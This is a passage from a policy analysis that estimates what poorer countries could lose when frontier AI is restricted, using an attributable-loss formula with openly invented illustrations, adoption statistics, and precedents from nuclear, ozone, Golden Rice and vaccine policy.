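| World Bank scenario | Extra productivity growth each year | Extra productivity by the end of 2039 |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of existing estimates | 0.6 points | 9% |
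| Optimistic estimates | 1 point | 15% |
| Best decade any economy has had, repeated worldwide | 1.9 points | 30% |

The World Bank calls these estimates upper bounds, partly because they assume that poor countries gain as much as rich ones. Its economists also expect large effects to arrive gradually. In Europe, electricity eventually added about 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth, but that took decades because companies had to redesign their factories.

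In health, a single discovery could outweigh everything the trials have found. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. If a future model led to a vaccine that halved those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 300,000 more deaths. Even if the chance of such a vaccine were only one in ten, a year's delay would mean 30,000 more deaths on average. The vaccine's effect and its odds are invented, but the example shows why someone could find the trials disappointing and still think that poorer countries have an enormous amount to lose.

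The benefit would also have to reach people. Doctors in rich countries began to control HIV with drug combinations in 1996. Seven years later, only about 100,000 of the more than 4 million people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed treatment were receiving it. Poorer countries may therefore gain the most from future discoveries and still wait longest for them. Their largest possible gains are also the least certain. The gains that researchers have measured come from existing models.

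### Evidence that would settle the question

A much larger medical trial would help most. Only 31 of the patients in the Nairobi trial died or went to hospital, and Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in such rare events could take more than 100,000 patients. A health ministry could run a trial that large by introducing a tool district by district in random order, including in rural public clinics. Some districts should get an older model and others the newest one. Comparing the two groups would show what patients lose by waiting for a better model, which a comparison with no AI can't show.

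To test AI tutoring, researchers should give a comparison group the same number of after-school hours with a teacher but no AI, then test everyone again a year later. To test forecasts, they could send them to randomly chosen villages and compare harvests and incomes. They would have to choose whole villages because farmers talk to their neighbours. In each case, it would also help to have a third group where the same money is spent on something else, such as nurses or fertiliser.

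Economists need measurements from poorer countries to replace figures scaled down from American ones. Surveys could follow the same firms in Lagos or Dhaka before and after they adopt AI, and record sales, wages and jobs as well as hours saved. They should include firms that tried AI and gave up, since surveying only successful early users would make the gains look larger than they are.

Evidence on discoveries will take the longest to arrive, because a drug must pass several stages of trials before it reaches patients. Researchers can already check whether drugs found with AI pass each stage more often or faster than other drugs. They should count drugs for malaria and tuberculosis separately, because new treatments for conditions such as baldness would do little for the countries that fear being left behind.

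## How much of the loss a restriction would cause

By April 2025, nearly a quarter of internet users in high-income countries had taken up ChatGPT, compared with 0.7% of those in low-income countries, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). No safety regime caused that difference. Countries miss out on AI's benefits partly because of absent power lines, expensive phones and schools where most children don't learn to read, so blaming a restriction for everything a country misses would overstate the loss it causes.

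A restriction can fairly be blamed only for the attributable loss, the part of a lost benefit that people would have had without the restriction. The AI divide is a poor measure of this because it includes large losses that no restriction caused. It also leaves out absolute losses, such as those from a worldwide ceiling on training that held every country back equally.

### Four inputs

A rough estimate multiplies four numbers:

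attributable loss = yearly gain × share of uses × share of people × years of delay

- **Yearly gain** is what AI would be worth to the country each year if everyone could use it, including the models that the restriction holds back.
- **Share of uses** is the part of that gain that needs the restricted models, because no other model would do the job.
- **Share of people** is the part of the population that could otherwise have used them.
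- **Years of delay** is how much later those people get the benefit.

**Illustration: a country of 50 million people.** All the inputs are invented. AI would be worth $100 a year to each person, or $5 billion in total. A fifth of that gain needs the restricted models, a quarter of the people could have used them, and the restriction delays them by two years. The attributable loss is

$5 billion × 0.2 × 0.25 × 2 = $500 million,

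or $10 per person. If everyone had been able to use every model, the country would have gained $10 billion over the two years:

| What happens to the possible gain | Amount |
|---|---|
| People miss it because they lack power, a phone, a connection or skills | $7.5 billion |
| People get it anyway from models that stay available | $2 billion |
| People lose it because of the restriction | $0.5 billion |

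The country misses $8 billion, and the restriction causes about 6% of that.

Doubling any one input doubles the loss, so in that sense they all matter equally. But people can be far more certain about some inputs than others. The next table changes one input at a time, over a range that a reasonable person might defend:

| Input | Low | High | Attributable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain per person | $30 | $300 | $150 million to $1.5 billion |
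| Share of uses | 5% | 80% | $125 million to $2 billion |
| Share of people | 10% | 60% | $200 million to $1.2 billion |
| Years of delay | 0.5 | 3 | $125 million to $750 million |

The share of uses matters most here, and it depends heavily on how a government writes the restriction. The loss ranges from under $4 million with every input at its low value to over $21 billion with every input at its high value. A single figure for the cost of a restriction is therefore of little use unless its author states the inputs.

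The formula also works for deaths. The earlier comparison of delay with extinction risk assumed that each year of delay meant 5 million deaths. One way to get that figure is to suppose that AI would prevent 25 million deaths a year if everyone had it, that preventing half of those deaths would require the restricted models, and that 40% of people could have used them. With the shares from the illustration, the figure falls to 1.25 million, and cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth almost 66 years of delay rather than 16.

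### What keeps people from using AI now

The share of people is the easiest input to estimate. The World Bank gives these figures:

| | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| People with electricity, 2023 | Nearly everyone | Less than half |
| People who use the internet, 2024 | 93% | About a quarter |
| Adults who own any mobile phone, 2024 | 95% | 63% |
| Price of a typical smartphone, as a share of monthly income | About 4% | About 60% |

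If a quarter of people in low-income countries are online and 0.7% of those online used ChatGPT in April 2025, fewer than 2 in 1,000 people there were using it. Middle-income countries were also far behind, with 5.8% of internet users using it in the richer half of those countries and 4.7% in the poorer half.

Use has grown since then. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026), 27.5% of working-age people in the global North and 15.4% in the South used AI in the first quarter of 2026, and the gap was still widening. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* put use below 10% in some of the least developed countries. It also found that countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, used AI less than their incomes and internet access would suggest.

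Skills and institutions matter as well. About nine in ten 10-year-olds in sub-Saharan Africa can't read and understand a simple text. Officials in poorer countries often can't feed their records to an AI system because the information is scattered across PDF manuals, old computers and the memories of staff. A company may be unable to get the foreign currency or use the credit card it needs to pay a foreign AI provider. In the World Bank's survey of firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, those that didn't use AI mostly gave a lack of knowledge or the cost as their main reason. Laws and regulations were also an option, but not one of the leading answers.

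Governments create some of these barriers themselves. When Kenya abolished its 16% value added tax on mobile handsets, purchases more than tripled. A domestic phone tax could plausibly keep more Kenyans from using AI than a foreign safety rule would.

The evidence supports the view in the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* that technology is "no longer the biggest bottleneck". About 900 million people in sub-Saharan Africa are offline and can't use any model, so a restriction on frontier models would take nothing directly from them. The World Bank also expects AI to raise productivity more than twice as much in advanced economies as in developing ones, and attributes about two-thirds of that gap to slower adoption.

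However, national averages understate how many people a restriction could affect in Nairobi or Lagos. About a fifth of small formal firms in the six surveyed countries use AI chatbots, not far below the quarter that do in the United States. A limit on new models would also mostly affect benefits that are years away, when more people will be online. An estimate of the loss should therefore use the share of people who could have used the model when it would have reached them. A nurse who has a phone and electricity still loses a useful tool, even if most people in her country have neither.

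### How many uses need the best models

Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, says in the Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit from AI. He wants them to adopt AI quickly and to leave worries about human extinction to rich countries. But if he is right about large models, poorer countries would lose little from a limit on them, which is one of the best arguments for restriction.

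Some useful AI tools don't depend on new frontier models, so a ceiling on those models would not affect them. Nuru, a phone app that works offline, diagnoses crop disease from a photograph of a leaf more accurately than agricultural advisers do. Cough Against TB, which India's tuberculosis programme helped to build, analyses the sound of a person's cough and correctly flags nine in ten of those who have the disease. In Ghana, a mathematics tutor called Rori teaches by text message, and in a trial it raised scores by roughly a year's worth of learning for about $5 per student. Rori runs on a large model, but one that already exists.

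Governments in poorer countries also mostly buy predictive AI, which forecasts floods or scores applications rather than writing text. The share of current AI uses there that need a new frontier model is probably near the bottom of the range.

But this is partly because people use AI for what existing AI can do. Small models do worse on complex or open-ended tasks, and even the largest models do much worse in African languages than in English or French. A more capable model might make a good Hausa-speaking medical adviser possible, and no count of present uses would include that benefit.

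Scientific discoveries differ from direct uses in another important way. A child who gets a new malaria vaccine doesn't need a smartphone, electricity at home or parents who can read. She needs a clinic or a visiting nurse. If a future model were needed to find the vaccine, both shares in the formula could be high:

| Kind of benefit | Share of uses | Share of people | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
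| Using a chatbot or an app | 10% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Receiving a treatment that AI helped to discover | 80% | 70% | 56% |

These shares are also invented, but the difference between the rows is realistic. The share of the possible gain lost to the restriction is more than 20 times as large for discoveries as for direct use, so an estimate should treat the two separately. Because drug approval takes so long, a restriction may delay a treatment by less than it delays the model used to discover it.

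### How long people would have to wait

If a government or company withholds a closed model, people may be able to use an open-weight one instead. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. The blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) points out that this lag measures how long ago a closed model first reached the same level. In June the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model was well ahead of both.

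The lag also varies with the task. It is about seven months for working out from photographs how to assemble furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

If a restriction denies a country the best closed models but an equally good open-weight model arrives four months later, the delay in the illustration falls from two years to four months, and the loss falls from $500 million to about $83 million.

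This argument doesn't work for a ceiling on training. The four-month lag shows how quickly other developers catch up with a leader who is free to advance. If a treaty stopped the leader and the followers at the same level, everyone would have to wait until the parties raised the ceiling. A ban on releasing open-weight models would be worse in one respect, because it would remove the substitute people use when they can't get a closed model. That substitute may be getting scarcer anyway. The World Bank reports that the open share of notable new models has fallen steadily since 2020.

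People also need hardware that can run a model they have downloaded. A model with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that store what it has learned) fits on a phone or laptop, but one with more than 100 billion usually needs a data centre. Sub-Saharan Africa has 18% of the world's people but 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, and only 5% of the region's data centres are ready for AI.

Models of a given capability are getting smaller and cheaper, which helps with this. In 2022, the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters. By 2024, the smallest such model had 3.8 billion. Over the same two years, the price of roughly 750,000 words of output at that level fell from about $20 to a few cents.

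People in poorer countries often wait first for a company to build a model and then for its abilities to become cheap. A pause in frontier development lengthens the first wait, but it need not lengthen the second for abilities that already exist. Engineers could spend the pause making those abilities cheaper, so a farmer in Malawi could keep getting better AI every year during the pause.

This has two limits. First, Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms, and a rule like that would remove much of what makes AI cheaper. Second, developers make many small models by compressing large ones or by training small ones to imitate them, and this source of progress would eventually run out if no larger models appeared.

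### What chip restrictions have done

The Trump administration dropped the American chip caps of January 2025 before they took effect, so they did no measurable damage to anyone's use of AI. Some investors may have postponed data centres during the four months when the caps looked likely, but nobody can observe what the caps would have done over several years.

As a rough calculation, suppose each of the 50,000 chips in a country's basic allowance could generate 500 words a second, and each user wanted 5,000 words a day. If the chips were in use a third of the time, they could serve about 144 million people, more than twice the population of Kenya. The cap would hardly have affected ordinary chatbot use there, though India would have outgrown it much sooner. But an AI agent working through long tasks can easily need a hundred times as many words. The same chips would then serve only 1.4 million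 people, and many Kenyan companies might have run short of computing power unless they used data centres abroad.

The IMF economists who modelled export restrictions assumed that access would fall by half. That assumption is far too pessimistic for a Kenyan who used only chatbots in 2025, but it might not be for a Kenyan company that wanted to train a large model or run thousands of agents.

China has been under chip export controls since October 2022. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. This lag doesn't show how much the controls slowed China. Without them, Chinese companies might have trailed by nearly as much, in which case the controls had little effect, or they might have taken the lead, in which case the controls set them back by more than seven months.

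Strict controls on American chips have not kept China years behind in AI. But China has its own chip industry, a huge market and many of the world's best AI engineers, and its companies stocked up on American chips before some of the rules tightened. A poorer country such as Bangladesh has none of these advantages, so the same controls could set its developers back for much longer. Its citizens might lose little, as long as they could use models from elsewhere.

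### Models withheld because they are good at hacking

In April 2026, Anthropic chose not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. It gave the model to selected organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. The partners it named at launch were nearly all American.

The head start lasts until attackers can get an equally capable model without safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months. A company that withholds a model therefore gives its partners a head start of roughly half a year.

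A bank in Nairobi gets part of the benefit when a partner repairs a flaw in a widely used operating system, because installing the update makes the bank safer. But no partner is likely to examine software that the bank's own staff wrote 15 years ago. When a good enough open-weight model appears, the bank and criminals get it on the same day. The bank may also take longer to use it, because many institutions in poorer countries run old systems and have few people who can detect an attack.

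This loss doesn't fit the formula well, because the bank misses protection against a danger that the spread of AI has itself increased. One could estimate it by comparing successful attacks on similar organisations with and without early access. The comparison should not be with releasing the model to everyone on the first day, because that would have given it to criminals before anyone had repaired anything, and countries with weak defences would probably have suffered most. The bank's reasonable complaint is that it was not among the early users.

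### Golden Rice

Earlier disputes about technology show how hard it is to attribute a loss to a restriction. Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many young children in poor countries. Researchers announced the first version of the rice in 2000, but no country approved it for commercial growing until the Philippines did in 2021.

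In *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014), the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that the delay in approving Golden Rice had led to the loss of about 1.4 million life-years in India over a decade. They calculated that, for the delay to make sense despite this loss, India's government must have thought approval would cost at least $199 million a year. They took this figure as a sign of how powerful the crop's opponents were.

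Their reasoning assumes that the rice was ready and lacked only approval. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who study farming and technology, dispute this in *Disembedding Grain* (2017). In the Philippines, where work on the crop was furthest along, they found that breeders still had no variety that yielded as well as the rice farmers already grew. Activists wrecked one trial plot in 2013, but Stone and Glover think technical problems explain the delay much better. The first version also contained very little beta-carotene. Developers didn't report one with up to 23 times as much until 2005, so regulators can't be responsible for the whole decade.

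In a 2010 article in *Nature*, Ingo Potrykus, one of the crop's inventors, blamed regulation for most of the delay. Supporters of the crop can reasonably argue that if strict rules make each field trial slow and expensive, breeders test fewer plants and take longer to solve technical problems. Both sides could then be partly right. If regulation caused three of the ten years, for example, it would be responsible for the loss of about 420,000 life-years, which is still terrible but less than a third of the figure usually quoted.

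Losses became easier to attribute in 2024, when a Philippine court halted commercial growing of the rice after regulators had approved it and farmers had begun to harvest it. Whatever health benefits Filipino children lost from then on, the court's decision clearly caused much of the loss. Similarly, the harm of withdrawing an AI model that clinics already use is much easier to show than the harm of delaying one that nobody has built.

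Caution in rich countries can also affect poorer ones, even without a ban. The World Bank notes that countries with closer ties to the European Union were more likely to ratify early an international agreement on the safety of genetically modified organisms, while those closer to the United States ratified it later or not at all. A country that depends on trade with a restrictive power might likewise copy its AI rules, and the losses would then spread beyond the places those rules legally cover.

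### COVID-19 vaccines

People can die because their country is left behind, even when no safety rule restricts its access. Oliver Watson and colleagues' *Global Impact of the First Year of COVID-19 Vaccination* (2022) uses a model of the pandemic to estimate that about 600,000 more people would have survived if vaccines had been supplied more fairly and every country had fully vaccinated 40% of its people by the end of 2021, as the World Health Organization wanted.

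Regulators had already approved the vaccines. Poorer countries went short because rich ones had bought most of the early doses, because India stopped large exports in the spring of 2021 to vaccinate its own people, and because some health services struggled to deliver the doses they received. Regulators had earlier made everyone wait several months for trial results, but that wait isn't part of the 600,000. If an international safety body had existed at the time, people might easily have blamed it for deaths it did nothing to cause.

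Watson and colleagues also estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented nearly 20 million deaths in their first year. A rule that delayed every vaccine by another month would probably have caused more deaths than unequal supply did. If trials showed that a new AI model saved lives at anything like that rate, delaying it would need an extraordinarily strong justification. Trials of AI have so far found no benefit close to that size, but the vaccines had also shown no such benefit until people developed and tested them.

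### If early leads compound

The formula assumes that people catch up completely as soon as the delay ends. Many supporters of the left-behind argument think they won't. In the illustration, the restriction costs $250 million in each of the two years. Here is the total if part of that yearly loss continues for another 20 years:

| After the restriction ends, the yearly loss | Total loss | Compared with the formula |
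|---|---|---|
| Disappears at once | $0.5 billion | The same |
| Halves every year | $0.75 billion | 1.5 times |
| Stays the same | $5.5 billion | 11 times |
| Grows by 5% a year | $9.2 billion | 18 times |

If the last row is right, even a short restriction could do serious damage, and the uncertainty about the other inputs would matter less.

There are good reasons to think leads can grow. A leading company attracts engineers and investors, and it gets more data from its users, which it can use to improve its models and win more users. In 2025, AI adoption grew nearly twice as fast in the global North as in the South, according to Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025*. Dickinson reports that the UN's scientific panel warns that gaps in computing power, skills and data could reinforce existing inequalities.

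Gill's example is the Industrial Revolution. Britain was about four times as rich per person as India when it began, and ten times as rich by the end of the 20th century. But this comparison has the same problem as the AI divide. Britain ruled India for much of that period, so late access to steam engines can explain only part of the gap.

More recent technologies have spread faster. Lower-income countries widely adopted the steam engine about 80 years after rich ones began using it, electricity after about 40 years, and computers and the internet after about 20. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. If people can start using a finished product that quickly, a two-year delay in its arrival is unlikely to harm them for 20 years. The first two rows of the table therefore seem more plausible than the last two for the use of AI.

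An AI developer that loses two years may also lose its engineers, investors and customers, which would set it back further. This compounding is therefore a stronger objection to chip caps that hold back only some countries than to a limit that also binds the leaders.

But even an equal, worldwide delay could cause a larger loss than the formula gives. The formula is about right if AI's benefits eventually level off, because people then reach the same level two years late. If AI instead keeps raising incomes and improving medicine for many decades, a two-year delay leaves everyone two years behind for that whole time. For someone who expects that kind of growth, the formula's answer is a minimum.

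## How a regime could limit or repay lost benefits

Governments that restrict frontier AI can limit how much people lose as a result. Narrow rules leave more uses unrestricted, cheap access to permitted models lets more people use them, and time limits keep delays from dragging on. Governments can also compensate people for some of the remaining loss. Most of these choices reduce safety to some degree. Two older treaties, on nuclear technology and the ozone layer, show how easily a promise of benefits can fail and what helps it succeed.

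### Restricting only the largest training runs

A high limit on training compute would let most developers, including universities, hospitals and local developers, keep building AI systems. A limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, about five times what it took to train GPT-4, would probably restrict only a few companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese.

The lower ceiling that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed, 10<sup>24</sup> operations, would affect more than chatbots. In 2024 the American company EvolutionaryScale reported using 1.07 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just over the limit, to train ESM3, a model that designs proteins. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, needed less than a hundredth as much and would have been allowed.

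A high ceiling on training computation weakens over time because engineers keep getting more out of the same computation. Epoch AI estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. If that rate continued, it would halve three times during a two-year pause, so a company training at the ceiling at the end of the pause could match a model that would have taken eight times as much computation at the start.

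The permitted models keep improving, which helps the farmer in Malawi but also helps anyone who wants a more dangerous model without breaking the rule. A government could compensate by halving the ceiling every eight months, but the limit would gradually reach the small developers it was supposed to spare. It seems better to leave the ceiling alone and test the strongest models below it, as long as the tests are good enough to detect when a permitted model has become dangerous.

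### Guaranteed access to approved models

In the imaginary country of 50 million people, the restriction cost $500 million over two years, while people got $2 billion of benefits from models that stayed available. A guarantee of access to those models protects the $2 billion, which the country could also lose if companies or foreign governments cut them off.

A regime could make the guarantee a condition of approval. A company that wanted to sell a tested model would have to offer it in every participating country, give a year's notice before withdrawing it, and charge less where incomes are lower. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), from the British research group Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), points out that a ChatGPT Plus subscription then cost $20 a month everywhere. A year's subscription would take at least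 a fifth of an average person's annual income in a low-income country. Netflix and Microsoft already vary their prices by country, though people in rich countries could disguise their location to get the cheaper rate.

The safest way to provide access is for the company to run the model on its own computers. It can then refuse dangerous requests and close an abuser's account. But this also lets the company, or its government, cut off a hospital in Nairobi from the model. At the Bridgetown summit, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted buyers, including small states, to be able to shut off a foreign model in an emergency. She said this "has to be a condition of the sale", as allAfrica reports. That would protect Barbados if a model caused harm, but it wouldn't stop a supplier from withdrawing access.

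Nuclear diplomats have a partial answer to that problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan. Donors pledged about $150 million for it, and the uranium arrived in 2019. A country that is complying with inspections can buy from the reserve if its normal supply fails for political reasons.

An AI version would hold copies of approved models, and enough computing power to run them, in several countries. It would need excellent security, because copying a model is much easier than stealing 90 tonnes of uranium. American export law could also prevent American companies from supplying copies.

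### What Article IV of the nuclear treaty delivered

The fuel reserve exists partly because an older, broader promise had disappointed people. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, most members agreed never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let inspectors check. In return, Article IV recognised their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. It also committed members to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge, giving due consideration to the needs of developing regions.

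The article doesn't specify an amount, a deadline or who decides whether a supplier has done enough. Developing countries have complained about the results for decades, mainly for three reasons.

Countries that supplied nuclear technology agreed among themselves on export rules beyond those in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1974 India, which had never joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which met in private and set conditions for exports. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, has repeatedly called such controls undue restrictions on a right the treaty guarantees. In 2008 the suppliers exempted India from one of their main conditions, which gave a country outside the treaty access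 to nuclear trade that members had accepted inspections to get.

Another complaint is that the IAEA's technical help for developing countries has less secure funding than its inspections. Members must pay for inspections through the agency's regular budget, while technical help, such as training and medical equipment, depends mostly on a voluntary fund, with a target of around €90 million a year in the early 2020s. Governments usually pay most of that, but they may withhold it, so a health ministry can't rely on it when planning a cancer ward.

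Lastly, not much nuclear energy arrived. Africa has one working nuclear power station, Koeberg, and South Africa built it before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while it was secretly making nuclear weapons. When the IAEA began a programme to expand cancer care in 2022, more than 20 African countries had no radiotherapy.

Export rules aren't the main reason many countries lack nuclear power. Nuclear power stations cost billions of dollars and need a large, stable grid, so many countries would have gone without them anyway. The complaint about inspections and aid is stronger, because the treaty's richer members could have chosen differently.

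The limits of a general right are also unclear. Iran cites Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to defend enriching uranium, which can produce fuel for a reactor or, if taken further, material for a bomb. The UN Security Council demanded in 2006 that Iran stop. A right to "peaceful AI" would lead to the same argument even sooner, since no general-purpose model is limited to peaceful uses. A list of specific models, services and payments would be harder to negotiate but much easier to enforce.

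The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted despite its disappointments. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. Most members evidently value having neighbours without nuclear weapons. This is a bit discouraging for a developing country negotiating over AI. Suppliers have little reason to deliver promised benefits if the treaty will hold without them, so the country would do better to ask for compensation before it signs.

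### Exemptions for medicine

Discoveries in medicine may be the largest benefit that a limit on frontier AI would delay, so patients have the most to gain from an exemption. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, made a similar exemption. Rich countries had to stop producing and importing CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals, by 1996, but people with asthma used CFC-powered inhalers and substitutes weren't ready. The treaty's members allowed "essential uses" that were necessary for health or safety and had no feasible alternative. They reviewed the quantities regularly, and the exemptions shrank as new inhalers reached the market.

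Exemptions can grow, as they did for farmers who used the pesticide methyl bromide. Rich countries were due to give it up in 2005. That year the United States obtained exemptions for more than a third of the amount it had used in 1991, much of it for crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. It took more than another decade to end nearly all of these uses.

An AI exemption would need tighter limits than either of these. The CFC in an inhaler can do little except power the inhaler, but a frontier model trained for medicine would have many other uses. If regulators exempted any training run with a medical purpose, any company could qualify by stating one.

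A safer exemption would let licensed researchers use an existing restricted model for a named project in a secure facility, with someone checking the results before they leave the facility. Regulators could also allow larger training runs for specialised models that have no general abilities, though biological models would still need testing for misuse. These measures would save some discoveries, but they wouldn't help if a discovery required a new general model that nobody may train. Opponents of a pause worry most about this case.

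### Time limits, and who has to win the vote

A time limit protects everyone who is waiting for the benefits, but its effect depends on what happens if governments can't agree. The Security Council's 1990 sanctions on Iraq had no end date. Lifting them required a new resolution, which the United States or Britain could veto, and most of them lasted until 2003 despite the harm to ordinary Iraqis. If a restriction instead expires unless members renew it, one determined government may be able to end it by blocking renewal while the danger remains.

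Letting limits on frontier AI expire by default is dangerous if the chance of catastrophe is anywhere near 10%, but sensible if it is 0.01%. A compromise would let the ceiling rise in small steps on fixed dates unless a technical body reports that models have failed specified tests. Member states could overrule that body only by a large majority. Raising the ceiling in small steps would make a sudden jump at the end of a pause less likely.

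Countries that accept a restriction should be careful about giving up a scheduled review of it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a term of 25 years, after which members had to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely in exchange for political promises, including further progress on disarmament. Many non-nuclear states have since regretted how little they got, and they no longer have an expiry date to bargain with.

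### Publishing the loss

A duty to estimate forgone benefits doesn't directly save anyone, but it makes the losses from a restriction harder to ignore. American agencies have had to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations since 1981. They have traditionally concentrated on effects inside the United States, so an American rule that kept a model from Kenyan clinics could pass such a test without any estimate of the losses to Kenyans. An AI regime should require estimates by country, with separate estimates for income, health and learning.

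The estimate should give a range, state its inputs, and say how large a reduction in risk would justify the loss. For a two-year pause that caused 1.25 million deaths a year, the lower of the two illustrative figures for delay, the reduction would have to be about 0.03 percentage points. Officials would still have to judge whether the pause would achieve that, but they could argue about a specific number.

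The main danger in publishing estimates of lost benefits is bias. The losses will look more certain than the gains in safety, because someone can count the patients who didn't get a tool but nobody can identify a catastrophe that didn't happen. Companies will also supply generous estimates of what their next model would have achieved. The UN's scientific panel on AI may be the best available author of these estimates, since its members don't sell models and can't impose restrictions. After each review, the panel should compare its forecasts with what happened.

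### The ozone treaty's grace period and fund

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, refrigerators were still a luxury in much of the world, and rich countries had used most of the CFCs. Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year got ten extra years to comply. China and India considered this inadequate and stayed out at first. In June 1990, members agreed in London to add a Multilateral Fund, and both countries joined within two years.

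The fund started work in 1991 with $240 million for its first three years. Rich countries have since contributed more than $4 billion, and in 2023 they agreed on a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026. Several features made it more reliable than Article IV:

- Each rich country's contribution follows a set scale, and donors have paid the great majority of what they owed.
- Seven developing and seven developed countries run the fund, and a contested decision needs a majority in each group.
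- It pays the "incremental cost" of complying. A refrigerator factory in India could claim the cost of converting its production line, but not of the factory.
- The treaty acknowledges that developing countries' ability to comply depends on receiving money and technology. A country that doesn't receive them can report this, and members then have to consider the case before treating it as a violator.

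Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries froze their use of CFCs in 1999 and ended it by 2010, apart from a few exemptions. Every UN member has joined the treaty. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic.

A similar fund for AI is unlikely to work as well. Chemists had found substitutes for CFCs, so the CFC fund could pay a factory to switch, and a family in Delhi could still buy a refrigerator. Nobody has a safe substitute for a frontier model that doesn't exist yet. Incremental cost was also fairly easy to check, because the factory had invoices. The nearest equivalent for AI is the attributable loss, and a reasonable estimate of it can be wrong by a factor of ten.

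The grace period would work even less well for AI. Developing countries used so few CFCs in 1987 that ten more years did limited damage. One AI model trained in an exempt country could do all the damage a restriction was meant to prevent, and the largest companies would have a strong incentive to move there. A grace period makes sense for audits, reporting and other paperwork that burdens small developers, but not for the ceiling.

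### Who wants to share AI's benefits, and which ones

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that several proposals for international AI agreements already combine safety with benefit-sharing, which means giving other countries access to AI, its proceeds or the means to use it. Dennis and colleagues find three motives for benefit-sharing: to speed up growth in poorer countries, to enable those countries to build and control their own technology, and to influence what other governments do, including getting them to join a safety agreement.

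These motives can conflict. A government that wants allies may offer other countries cheap AI on the condition that they buy only from its companies, creating the dependence the second group wants to escape. A safety agreement would use the same kind of leverage for a better purpose, but a poor country might find the offer just as hard to refuse.

GovAI's researchers also distinguish three things a donor could share: the inputs for building AI, such as chips and training; the use of finished models; or money. Money is the most flexible, because a country can spend it on whatever it needs most, whether that is AI or nurses. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. OpenAI once capped investors' returns with a similar aim, but by the time of the GovAI report it was reportedly planning to drop the cap.

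Some benefits may also spread without help as AI gets cheaper, so Dennis and colleagues advise donors to start with electricity, internet connections, and applications for health, farming and schools. These carry little risk and would be useful whether or not anyone restricts frontier AI.

### The UN's plans for a fund

In 2024, the UN AI Advisory Body recommended a global fund for AI to put "a floor under the AI divide". The fund would collect money, computing time, data and models from governments and companies, and give them to countries that can't get them otherwise. The members said explicitly that they didn't intend to guarantee anyone access to the most advanced computing.

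In a July 2025 report to the General Assembly, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (A/79/966), UN Secretary-General Guterres set out ways to pay for building AI capacity. The report sorts countries into five tiers, from those with almost no AI capacity (tier 0) to those that develop leading models (tier 4). A fund with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion would help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. Tier 1 means roughly a national strategy, some computing power at a university or ministry, a few specialists and some pilot projects. The fund would have benchmarks and close once it had met its goals.

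The sums are small but may still be hard to raise, because every contribution would be voluntary. One suggestion is for technology platforms to donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion a year at the lower rate would take $10 trillion of transactions. The report cites a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But the charge is compulsory for passengers flying from France, its biggest source of money, so it is a much better precedent for a tax than for a donation.

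A more dependable suggestion is to issue AI bonds modeled on those that fund Gavi, the vaccine alliance. Gavi's donors sign legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sells bonds against them so that Gavi can spend the money at once. If AI bonds worked the same way, a donor that changed its mind would still owe the money.

Other funds exist or are planned. African leaders resolved in 2025 to set up a $60 billion AI fund. The United Nations warned that several such funds had been announced without a clear source of money, and that 48 vulnerable countries outside Africa might get nothing even if the African fund covered the whole continent.

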